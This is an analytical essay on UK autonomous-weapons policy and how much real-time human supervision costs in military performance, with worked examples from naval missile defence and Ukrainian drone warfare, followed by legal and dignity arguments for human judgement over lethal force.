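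In June 2013 the MP Paul Flynn asked how a naval weapon that works entirely automatically once someone has set its parameters differs from a fully autonomous weapon. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, answered that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element" (Parallel Parliament, 2013). He gave the example of a ship under missile attack, where an operator would not need to press a button every second to keep the defences firing.

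This already contains most of the 2022 argument, but Burt's distinction was weak. Earlier in the debate he had accepted the broad definition of lethal autonomous robots, based on selecting and engaging targets, which seems to include a ship's gun in automatic mode. He could say only that the robots were "a step beyond". He also repeated a promise that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without human involvement. The 2022 policy does not distinguish between offensive and defensive systems in this way.

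For a while, the assurances became more specific. In November 2014 Lord Astor said that in British operations a person assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. A small number of defensive systems, such as Phalanx, acquired targets themselves, but a human still had to authorise firing. Since Phalanx can fire by itself in automatic mode, "authorise" presumably included switching that mode on. Lord Astor called meaningful human control "an emergent concept" that the government was working to define. His full answer appears in Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*.

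The Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine publication, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, relied mainly on a distinction between automated and autonomous machines. An automated system follows predefined rules, so people who know the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands "higher-level intent and direction", perceives its environment and chooses a course of action. It doesn't depend on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. People can predict its overall activity but may not be able to predict its individual actions. The ministry thought that no such weapon existed or was likely to exist for many years, if at all.

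This definition made it easy to promise not to build autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) points out that the promise could sound progressive without limiting Britain's freedom to develop increasingly autonomous weapons. A munition that searched an area and attacked whatever matched a stored signature would count only as "automated" under the definition. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries and wanted the government to change it within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. The ministry replied that there was no international consensus on a definition to align with, as Parallel Parliament records.

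In a January 2021 letter to campaigners, the Ministry of Defence (2021) still promised that the operation of British weapons would always be under human control and that no British weapon would be capable of attacking targets without it. The ministry wrote that there had been "no change in UK policy".

The wording had changed by 1 November 2021, when peers from several parties pressed Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, to promise that a person would be involved in every decision to use lethal force. She replied that British forces "do not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement", and repeated the sentence when another peer asked her to confirm that no drone or AI could take a life without human engagement (Parallel Parliament, 2021). UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, noticed that this offered less reassurance about the future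 than the old promise, because it described what the forces were doing at the time rather than what British weapons would always be like. In January 2022 Jeremy Quin, another defence minister, extended the new standard to future deployments, adding the word "meaningful" and a reference to the whole lifecycle. Annex C uses nearly the same words.

The 2022 policy was therefore less of a reversal than the sentence about constraint might suggest, because ministers had treated parameters as a form of human control since 2013. The ministry did abandon the definition that had let it avoid the subject. It now accepted, more candidly than in 2017, that the debate was about weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and that some of them could be acceptable. It also replaced a promise that there would always be human control with a standard that officials would apply case by case.

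### From a ship's defences to other weapons

Watts pointed out that air defence systems of this kind have protected British forces from fast attacks for decades while operating within set parameters. Their long use supports the first premise for air defence, but supports it much less for a weapon that leaves its base to look for targets.

The munition in the earlier example, which searches for a radar for up to 30 minutes, does not need to respond within seconds. A person with a working link would often have time to look at the target before the munition struck. Any good reason to do without supervision here would have to be something other than human reaction time. An enemy might jam the link, but the ministry did not make that argument in its 2022 policy.

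The 2017 doctrine, now withdrawn, distinguished more carefully between brief defensive fire and long missions. It justified automatic fire by Phalanx and its land-based version on the grounds that their automatic modes served only to destroy incoming rockets in self-defence, within very limited parameters and with self-destructing ammunition. The ministry also reasoned that compliance with the law was easier to demonstrate if a person clearly had too little time to respond. But it noted that a commander who gives an order assumes the system will go on behaving predictably, and that predictability tends to fall as the mission and its surroundings become more complex. On long missions in complex scenarios, the people with legal responsibility would therefore have to exercise "some level of supervision throughout". This implied a two-way data link, although perhaps not a continuous one.

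That passage concerned large unmanned aircraft, and half an hour may not count as a long mission. Still, the doctrine pointed out that the argument for letting a ship's gun fire by itself does not carry over to a weapon that roams, and it named duration and complexity as the two differences that matter. The 2022 policy's page on weapons uses neither as a test.

The ministry wrote that the right degree of autonomy and type of human control need careful consideration "on a case-by-case basis", which answers the charge that it generalised from one example. Officials would decide what human involvement each weapon needed as systematically as lawyers review new weapons. On this view, the missile example is only an argument against a blanket rule, and autonomy in a loitering munition would need a separate justification.

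This reply is logically sound, but outsiders cannot predict or check the decisions because the ministry did not say what would count for or against supervision in a given case. The Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, asked when the government would see supervision as a constraint, and whether it could assure him that British weapons would remain under human supervision whenever a decision to take a human life was made. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) reproduces Baroness Goldie's answer of 5 September. She said that control without real-time supervision might be appropriate "in certain cases" and repeated the hypersonic missile example. She did not give the assurance, but said that human responsibility must always be clear, as must the means by which people exercise control and the limits of that control.

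The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (8 August 2022) proposes a manual on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The government wrote that distinction requires "the ability to observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement". To assess proportionality, the person who decides to attack must understand the attack's context and object. People may use autonomous systems to help them take precautions, but they cannot hand the duty over to the system.

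A ship's captain can do much of this before switching the gun to automatic. For a munition flying over a village, someone has to know whether a judgement made at launch will still hold half an hour later. The government listed that problem among the questions for states to discuss, including where human control must be present and when commanders might wish to abort.

### First reactions

Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* was an initial reaction from members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign. They welcomed the government's recognition that there was a line machines should not cross, its acceptance that ethics as well as law should help decide where the line lay, and its decision to drop the "higher-level intent" definition, which they called "sci-fi-esque".

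The campaigners' main complaint was that "context appropriate human involvement" could mean "almost anything". The government was in effect asking the public to leave the matter to the military. The campaigners also found no limits on how long or over what area a weapon operates, and nothing about human understanding of its target profile, the description that triggers an attack. This criticism bears on the first premise of the ministry's argument. If parameters are to replace supervision, it matters which parameters people must set and how tightly, but the ministry mentioned only "operational parameters" in general. The campaigners also found nothing on whether machines may identify and fire on human beings.

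The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel included Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, and Merel Ekelhof, whose work on control across the targeting process largely overlaps with the ministry's argument. But according to Annex B, the panel had no part in creating the policy on lethal autonomous weapons. It had met three times and advised on the ethical principles, and it had no power to make decisions.

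*Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, describes 18 months of work with the ministry on those principles and discussions with more than 100 experts and other interested people, including critics of defence. The ministry said that the principles drove its approach to autonomous weapons, so this work had some indirect influence on Annex C. But the panel should not be cited as having endorsed the argument about supervision, because the members best placed to test that argument had not been involved in making the policy.

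Other critics objected to the government's refusal to support a treaty, including Verity Coyle of Amnesty International at a parliamentary hearing on 7 September, reported in Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2022). Croft told the same hearing that letting an AI select targets changes the ethical framework for war and raises questions of human dignity.

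Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances*, published that December, is harsher. The campaign group called the ministry's approach to the hazards of AI "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment" and suspected that officials would use the ethical principles mainly to deflect criticism. It expected the armed forces to start with closely supervised systems in low-risk work such as logistics, then supervise less as the technology improved and moved into weapons. Sidharth Kaushal of the defence think tank RUSI had also told the September hearing that AI would probably start with mundane supporting tasks, much as aircraft first served battleships as spotters, and he thought it would probably take ten years or more to affect warfare substantially. The policy's wording neither requires nor prevents the decline in supervision that Drone Wars UK predicted, but leaves it to the ministry's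 discretion. On 20 September Baroness Goldie had said that officials were still considering how to elaborate "context appropriate human involvement".

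## How real-time supervision can reduce performance

The Ministry of Defence's example of a ship under hypersonic attack concerns only time. Supervision also needs a working link between the person and the weapon, and it takes up the person's attention, which an enemy can exhaust by attacking with many weapons at once. How much supervision reduces performance depends on the kind. A weapon that must wait for approval loses time before every shot, while one that a person can only veto keeps firing unless someone intervenes. Neither kind is possible if the force cannot keep the link open.

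### Seconds to defend a ship

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is quite close. The greatest distance at which a ship's radar can see it, in kilometres, is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. A radar on a 30-metre mast can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 32 kilometres away. At Mach 3, roughly a kilometre per second near sea level, the missile covers that distance in 31 seconds.

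The crew have only part of the 31 seconds to decide. Suppose the radar needs 6 seconds to establish a reliable track and the ship's interceptor averages 700 metres per second. To destroy the attacker 5 kilometres away, the ship must fire about 12 seconds before the attacker would hit it, because the interceptor takes 7 seconds to travel that distance and the attacker would take 5. This leaves 13 seconds for a person to understand the situation and decide. If the crew want to destroy the attacker 10 kilometres away, which might leave time for a second shot, they have about one second. On these assumptions, every second of thought brings the interception about 400 metres closer to the ship.

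A slower missile makes the problem much easier. Cruise missiles used by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, travel at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). Such a missile takes about 104 seconds to cover 32 kilometres. A captain who thought for 15 seconds could still destroy it more than 17 kilometres from the ship.

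The crew's warning time depends on the missile's flight path as much as its speed. A missile at an altitude of 30 kilometres is above the ship's horizon from more than 700 kilometres away, and at Mach 5 it would take about eight minutes to arrive. A hypersonic missile could therefore give the crew more warning than a slower one that skims the waves, but only if the radar can detect it at that distance. If the radar first detects it at 200 kilometres, the crew have just over two minutes.

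Forces can also gain time by raising the sensor. An aircraft's radar at 3,000 metres could detect the sea-skimming missile from about 235 kilometres, a distance the missile would cover in nearly four minutes at Mach 3. The navy would need to keep an aircraft in the right place and linked to the ship.

American crews in the Red Sea have had to make such decisions under fire. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS that a Houthi missile hits about 75 seconds after launch, and that a destroyer's captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot it down, The Palestine Chronicle reported. According to CBS News, crews also often have only seconds to choose a weapon. These accounts support the ministry's claim that human reaction time is a serious constraint. But people were still making the decisions, and their ships had shot down more than a dozen anti-ship ballistic missiles.

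The loss in this case comes from requiring approval. Allowing a veto barely reduces performance if the weapon fires as soon as it is ready. But if the weapon pauses for five seconds so that someone can object, the interception distance against the Mach 3 missile falls by about 2 kilometres, as it would with a five-second approval. The communications link is hardly a problem because the crew and the weapon are on the same ship.

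### The USS Gravely

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* cites four US officials, who said destroyers had previously intercepted these missiles at eight miles or more. A missile travelling at 1,100 kilometres an hour covers a mile in a little over five seconds. If fresh approval had been required at that point, the gun might well have fired too late.

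It is much less clear that human delay let the missile get so close. In Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defence official confirmed the incident but would not say why the ship had used its last-ditch weapon when destroyers carry others with a longer range. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested the missile may have flown low enough to escape detection until late. The crew may also have fired other weapons and missed. US Central Command did not say whether the Gravely was the target, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024).

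Naval News' opinion article *Close Call in the Red Sea* argued that an interception by Phalanx in automatic mode looks more like a necessity than a commander's deliberate choice. It is not publicly clear which mode the Gravely's crew had selected. In either case, the incident supports having a final layer of defence that can fire without waiting for anyone, but it offers little evidence about the longer-range missiles, where a captain usually has more time.

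The Gravely's narrow escape was also unusual. Over 15 months the Houthis attacked US Navy warships 170 times, according to Defense One (2025). Crews could prepare for some of these attacks. In the hours before the destroyer USS Stockdale came under fire, sailors adjusted the ship's radar and tactics at least three times using analysis from a naval base. Such preparation leaves the crew less to work out once a missile appears, although the missile arrives just as quickly.

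### When jamming cuts the link

Supervising a drone several kilometres away depends on radio. A jammer broadcasts powerful signals on the drone's frequencies, so the drone cannot pick out the operator's commands, or the operator loses the video. CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger equipment disrupts signals over much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, especially when a drone descends to attack. The operator is therefore most likely to lose contact near the target, where steering matters most.

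Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept records of this problem while serving for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small, usually explosive quadcopters that a pilot steers through video goggles. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reported that enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of his team's sorties. Pilots who expected to lose the signal near the ground sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped inertia would carry it there.

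Terminal guidance uses a small camera and computer to keep a drone on target if jamming cuts the pilot's link. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, identifies it on the video and flips a switch to lock on. One algorithm then follows the target in the image while another steers. The drone can continue without the link, though some systems let the pilot make small corrections if the link survives. A pilot who locks on from outside a 300-metre jamming zone therefore doesn't need the link inside it. The TFL-1, a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine.

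Russian developers have taken a similar approach with their Tyuvik drones, which they say can strike autonomously after an operator has determined the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

### How much terminal guidance improves hit rates

The most widely quoted figures come from the CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A unit can then often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. CSIS obtained these figures from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies, several of which agreed on them. It did not run a trial, and some of the companies sell the technology. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits its figures only if the starting rate is about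 20 percent. Starting from 10 percent, it would be at least sevenfold.

Not all of the gain comes from doing without the link, because the comparison also mixes the effect of jamming with the effect of poor piloting. CSIS found that highly skilled pilots typically hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time without terminal guidance. Terminal guidance also helps with signal delays of two to three seconds and with moving vehicles, both of which can make a pilot miss even when the link works perfectly.

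Jajcay's records allow a rough check of the CSIS figure. His team hit its target and detonated the charge in 43 percent of sorties. Besides the 31 percent lost to enemy jamming, about 3 percent failed because of unannounced friendly jamming and at least 3 percent because of interference from other drones. If those 37 percent had succeeded as often as the other 63 percent, the overall success rate would have been about 68 percent. This is close to the CSIS figure, but it comes from one team and assumes that terminal guidance could have rescued every sortie that lost its signal, including those in which the pilot had not yet found the target, which it could not have done. The 43 percent also excludes missions the team declined because of weather, technical faults or interference. With those included, the success rate was between 20 and 30 percent.

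More recent claims are similar, and the evidence for them is not much better. Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) reports The Fourth Law's claim that its module makes a drone four times more likely to hit. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that the first ten test launches all hit their targets. A drone that hits three times out of four would still hit ten times in a row in about one of every 18 such tests, so ten launches cannot establish a rate near 100 percent. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reported in July that terminal guidance had largely solved the problem Jajcay described and had spread from FPV drones to larger fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front.

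Jamming can also sharply reduce the accuracy of precision weapons that nobody steers after firing. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reported that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur artillery rounds from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. These rounds rely on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam, rather than on a human operator, so the drop is not evidence of how much human supervision reduces performance.

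### What the drone gives up

With terminal guidance, a person still selects the target, so the American directive would class these drones as semi-autonomous. The pilot has already approved the attack, so terminal guidance improves performance by removing the need for a link, not the need for approval. However, the pilot gives up the chance to call off the attack. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 450 metres in about 16 seconds. A civilian could walk into view in that time, but far less can change than during a 30-minute search.

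The hit rates from Ukraine therefore support letting a drone finish an attack after a person has chosen the target, but they do not measure how well a drone would choose targets itself. Many developers have left that choice to the operator. For example, the American company Perennial Autonomy has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of Bumblebee drones whose software identifies possible targets for the operator to choose from (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*).

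The argument for letting a weapon select its own target is strongest when wide-area jamming cuts the link before anyone has seen the target, because the pilot then has nothing to lock on to. A commander can send a weapon that selects its own target, use some other weapon or leave the target alone. CSIS describes a company, ZIR System, whose software can already run a mission to find and attack targets in a specified zone without communications. The radar-hunting munition in the earlier example would work in the same way. A rule requiring real-time supervision would let the enemy prevent such a weapon from attacking by jamming its link.

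Armed forces can sometimes protect the control link instead of making drones autonomous. Many Ukrainian and Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without radio and so cannot be jammed. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Their rapid spread weakens the argument that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy, since a pilot with a cable can watch and steer until impact.

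The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, and it can snag if the drone circles or doubles back. Jajcay wrote in 2025 that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range. In March 2026, the Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* reported that fibre prices had risen by 650 percent, with AI and drones competing for the same cable. Kostiuk and colleagues gave a typical range of 10 to 25 kilometres for Russian models, with some reports of up to 65. The fixed-wing drones Axe describes hunt in a zone that stretches around 150 miles (240 kilometres), too far for any cable of this kind to reach across.

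### How many weapons one person can supervise

Even with perfect communication links, the time needed to judge each attack limits how many weapons one operator can supervise. If an operator needs 30 seconds to judge each proposed attack, and each weapon proposes one every five minutes, the operator can handle at most ten weapons.

In practice the limit is lower, because the operator can only reach ten if the requests arrive at perfectly even intervals. If they arrive at random, some have to queue. A standard formula gives the average wait before the operator turns to a request as

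30 × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u)) seconds

where u is the share of the operator's time that decisions take up. The formula assumes that every decision takes exactly 30 seconds and that new requests keep arriving while others wait.

| Weapons | Share of the operator's time | Average wait | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
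| 9 | 90% | 135 seconds | 165 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

With eight weapons, a request takes a minute and a half on average, during which a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels a kilometre. If fatigue slows the operator by a fifth, from 30 seconds per decision to 36, the average wait rises from one minute to more than seven, because the operator no longer has enough spare time to clear the queue.

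Real-time supervision reduces performance mainly when it requires approval, because weapons sit idle while they wait. A veto does not delay them, but an operator who can study only one attack at a time will miss some of the others, so the force maintains its performance with less supervision. Supervision also requires a communications link, which can cause delays. Jajcay's team shared a handful of frequencies with as many as a dozen others and sometimes waited half an hour for one to become free, so radio capacity limited the team before the pilots' attention did.

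Commanders can raise the limit by adding operators or making each decision quicker. In 2026 Ukraine tested an interceptor drone that automated 95 percent of an engagement with a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, and left the operator with one click, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). If a decision took five seconds instead of 30, the ten-weapon limit would rise to 60. Five seconds may be enough when the target is a drone that sensors have clearly identified in the sky, but when it is a vehicle on a village street, so short a decision could turn approval into the kind of button-pressing that Article 36 warned about.

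Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, told Defense One that "like 10 guys" might one day approve all interceptions. Ten people could be enough, though this depends less on the total number of drones than on how closely together they come. If 500 drones attacked over five hours and each approval took 30 seconds, each person would be busy for 25 minutes, or about 8 percent of the time. If all 500 had to be dealt with in ten minutes, the job would take at least 25 people.

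The same arithmetic applies to software that recommends targets. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says in AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the war against Iran. At 30 seconds each, one officer could approve them all in a little over eight hours. Reviewing each for an hour would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a substantial staff, but a force able to strike 1,000 targets a day could supply it, so if reviewers give each target only half a minute, the force has chosen to use its people or time elsewhere.

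That choice is harder for a smaller army. Army Technology (2026) reports that Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes on Russian targets in 2025. Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones it bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced, so people presumably piloted most of the drones used in these strikes. An army can evidently sustain a very large campaign with one pilot per drone. But Ukraine is short of soldiers, and CSIS found that its military wants autonomous systems largely to take people out of direct combat. An army in that position might accept a somewhat worse hit rate if one soldier could do the work of eight.

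### Saturation attacks and swarms

In a saturation attack, an enemy sends more weapons than the defenders can handle at once. The ship's captain had 13 seconds to decide about one Mach 3 missile. If four appeared together and each needed a separate five-second approval, approving them all would take 20 seconds, and at least one missile would get closer than planned. As of early 2024, American destroyers had mostly shot down one or two targets at a time, according to Military Times, and van Tol said it was not yet clear how well crews would handle salvos.

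The captain could instead approve the defence as a whole, letting the weapons engage anything that approached at missile speed. Targets would no longer queue for approval, and someone could still order the weapons to stop. But the captain would no longer judge each target separately, which matters little unless one of them might be something other than a missile, such as an airliner.

Ukraine's air defences have faced much larger saturation attacks, though mostly with slower weapons. On 15 nights in 2025 Russia attacked with more than 500 drones. Ukraine intercepted 98 percent of long-range drones in February but as few as 80 percent in October, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%”*.

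These figures do not show that large attacks overwhelm human decision-makers, because defenders can also run out of interceptors or fail to detect drones. Nor does the size of an attack reliably predict its success. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that the effectiveness of some large attacks fell to 5 percent, whereas attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day reached 40 to 50 percent.

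Swarms would put the attacker's operators under the same pressure. In a true swarm, many drones share information and adjust their actions together, too quickly for a person to direct each one. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian units usually fly only three to eight drones together, with software that coordinates their routes, roles and timing. Soldiers at the front were cautious about larger formations because of unreliable communications, overloaded networks, higher costs and the difficulty of using AI in fast-changing combat. The three-to-eight range describes current use and is not a measured limit on how many drones one person can supervise.

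In these groups, the number of decisions can also differ from the number of weapons. When eight drones attack a single position that a person has chosen, one approval can cover them all, and adding more drones barely increases the operator's work. But if each drone looks for a different target, someone must make eight judgements or leave them to the software. Supervising a swarm is therefore demanding mainly when its members attack separate targets.

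### Attacks that can wait

Many attacks are not urgent enough for the delay from supervision to matter much. Jajcay's sorties took about 15 minutes from request to strike even in optimal conditions, so a 30-second approval would add about 3 percent. His team mostly used drones to strike targets again after another weapon, such as a mortar, had hit them.

Long-range strikes allow even more time, because a fixed target such as a refinery will not move while analysts check the plan. CSIS interviewed an operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone used against Russian oil refineries. Before a mission he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the target and sets out the flight minute by minute. The route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. The drone flies some of the route autonomously, but an operator still largely guides the final approach by hand, sometimes to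 a target more than 1,250 kilometres away.

The performance argument applies to fewer attacks than its supporters sometimes suggest, but it remains valid for some. Waiting for supervision can mean missing a target, since supply lorries move and a mobile radar may transmit for only a few minutes. Jamming can also make supervision impossible even when there is no hurry. The effect of supervision on performance therefore varies enormously between attacks. It may decide whether a ship survives but make little difference to a planned strike on a building. Requiring supervision in both cases would seriously weaken the ship's defence, while a general exemption would give up supervision of the planned strike for almost no military gain.

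### Faster fire and faster mistakes

Speed improves performance only if the weapon attacks the right targets. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is a military failure as well as a human disaster. Watts told the parliamentary inquiry that operators of air-defence systems have sometimes found it hard to exercise deliberate control because the systems are fast, complex and demanding to supervise. As their role changed from controlling the systems to monitoring them, some operators appear to have lost track of the situation and of how the systems were choosing targets.

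Software can also repeat a mistake faster than a person can notice it. Ten weapons that each attack once every five minutes make 120 attacks an hour. If they share a fault that nobody recognises for half an hour, they could make 60 attacks before anyone stops them. Requiring a person to approve each attack would slow all 120, but it would also give that person a chance to catch the fault at the first bad recommendation.

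Whether the crew should wait depends on the harm the delay could cause and the harm it could prevent. Suppose a five-second check raises the chance that a missile gets through by 10 percentage points, and that a hit would kill 30 sailors on average. If the contact is a missile, the check leads to three more deaths on average. If it is an airliner with 150 people aboard, and the check would reveal this, waiting saves all 150. Counting only these lives, the crew should wait if the chance that the contact is an airliner is above about 2 percent.

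A target approaching at Mach 3 and 5 metres above the sea is unlikely to be an airliner. Its speed and low flight path leave the crew little time, but also make it unusually easy to identify. A slower aircraft at normal altitude is much easier to misidentify, though the crew can usually see it from farther away and have longer to check.

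## The case for human judgement over lethal force

The airliner calculation treats a human check as a way to catch mistakes, which a crew should skip when it would lead to more deaths than it prevents. Many people who want human judgement over lethal force find this reasoning incomplete or reject it. They argue that attackers cannot obey the law without such judgement, that killing by machine denies the victim's dignity, that nobody would be accountable for the deaths, and that automatic weapons could widen a war before any leader had decided to. Some of these arguments support requirements other than real-time supervision, such as a human decision before launch or a ban on certain targets whether or not anyone is supervising.

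### Surrender, injury and proportionality

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that an autonomous weapon's stored target profile cannot capture everything that makes a person a lawful target. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera could record exactly the same thing whatever the thief's purpose. A thief who acts for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who is helping the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack that person for as long as this lasts.

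Surrender is just as hard to recognise, because soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one about to shoulder a rifle and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy's line to get medical help. The law protects both surrendering and wounded soldiers, and a soldier can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds.

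Proportionality raises a different difficulty, because lawyers explain the rule with ideas such as good faith, common sense and the "reasonable military commander". In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, said it remained to be seen whether anyone could turn these ideas into a program. The value of a target also changes constantly during a conflict, so the amount of civilian harm the law allows changes too.

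Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology and a co-founder of ICRAC, the group whose standard effectively requires real-time supervision. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he contrasted the law with chess. A computer can apply the rules of chess without interpreting them, but soldiers have to interpret the laws of war afresh in each situation. He also wrote that no known computer system could weigh conflicting interpretations as a court does. That claim is much less convincing now that AI models can set out both sides of a legal dispute in detail.

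The ICRC's examples have held up better because they partly concern what a weapon can observe. Even a very capable model may be unable to work out a thief's motive from a few seconds of infrared video, but a drone pilot watching the same video may be unable to as well. This part of the argument therefore supports holding fire in doubtful cases as much as putting a person in charge.

Heyns accepted that people are not always better than robots at telling fighters from civilians. A frightened soldier may shoot an unknown person at once, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. He also discussed a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack it classed as unlawful. Heyns thought that whether a weapon could comply with the law would depend on the situation. One that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield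 might comply, but one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

The best reply to the legal argument is that the law binds people, and a commander can judge before launch whether an attack is lawful, so the weapon itself need not judge anything. This reply does not depend on how good machines become. The ICRC accepts much of it. It reasons that people must make the legal assessment, and that if a weapon acts without further intervention, they can only make it before activation. But it concludes that commanders must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee.

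Commanders can sometimes meet this standard when the targets are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships, because these are unlikely to become civilian objects during the attack. But a hotel is a military objective only while troops are using it, and a commander cannot know at launch whether the troops will still be there when the weapon arrives.

Even an attack on a radar raises a problem of proportionality if the radar can move next to a school, as in the earlier example. The ICRC allows some flexibility in assessing military advantage. If several munitions attack radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system, the commander may assess the value of each strike in light of the whole assault, but must still consider the civilians near each radar.

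Attacks on people are the hardest to judge in advance, partly because a successful attack changes the legal status of its targets. Suppose a commander sends 50 drones against 50 soldiers in a trench, all of them lawful targets at launch. By the time 20 drones have struck, many of the survivors may be wounded or trying to surrender. Drones that cannot recognise this will keep attacking people the law now protects. The ICRC warns that using such weapons at scale could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

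Under the legal argument, a person must make a decision before launch, and the weapon must operate within strict limits afterwards. The argument also supports real-time supervision, but only where feasible. The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot use a weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to protect civilians. If another weapon would let a person intervene and is feasible to use, the law may require the attacker to choose it.

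The Ministry of Defence's ship easily passes this test, at least against a missile that leaves no time for approval, because a slower defence would not work. The commander with the radar-hunting munition would have to explain why a supervised weapon would not be good enough. That might be easy under heavy jamming but very hard without it.

### Dignity

Asaro argued that nobody may take a life in war without an "informed and considered human decision" about that life. He separated the moral question of whether a machine should decide whom to kill from the empirical question of whether it can do so well, so he would object even to a weapon that recognised surrender better than any soldier. He compared this to a trial, where a defendant has a right to have people consider the evidence, question how a rule applies and hear an appeal. Replacing those people with a program would violate that right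 even if the program convicted fewer innocent people.

Heyns put a similar view to the UN Human Rights Council. He described a belief that a person somewhere must decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost. He noted that people let machines make line calls in sport but not decide court cases. The principle would protect enemy fighters as well as civilians. If the principle is sound, Heyns wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using autonomous weapons.

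Human Rights Watch's 2016 memorandum to CCW delegates, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, argues that empathy can restrain people from killing, but only if people choose the targets and when to fire. The ICRC likewise holds that only humans can understand the intrinsic value of a human life. The paper *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that orders from above and routine already weaken soldiers' moral restraint, and that autonomous weapons strengthen both effects.

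One objection is that an artillery shell does not understand death either, and few people think this makes shelling a special affront to dignity. Supporters of the principle can answer that the gunner understands it, and has aimed at a chosen place. This answer limits their case to weapons that leave the choice of victim open. Anti-personnel mines are such weapons, since they kill whoever steps on them, and most states have banned them. But the ICRC attributes that ban mainly to the mines' indiscriminate effects. The ban also leaves anti-vehicle mines lawful, although no human considers the case of the people they kill either. The history of mines therefore supports the dignity argument less than it first appears to.

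A more serious objection is that a strict principle of dignity could lead to more deaths. If attacks approved by people would kill ten civilians and the same attacks by autonomous weapons would kill six, the principle would still forbid the autonomous weapons, and four more civilians would die. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this to those four people, or to their families, as respect for human life.

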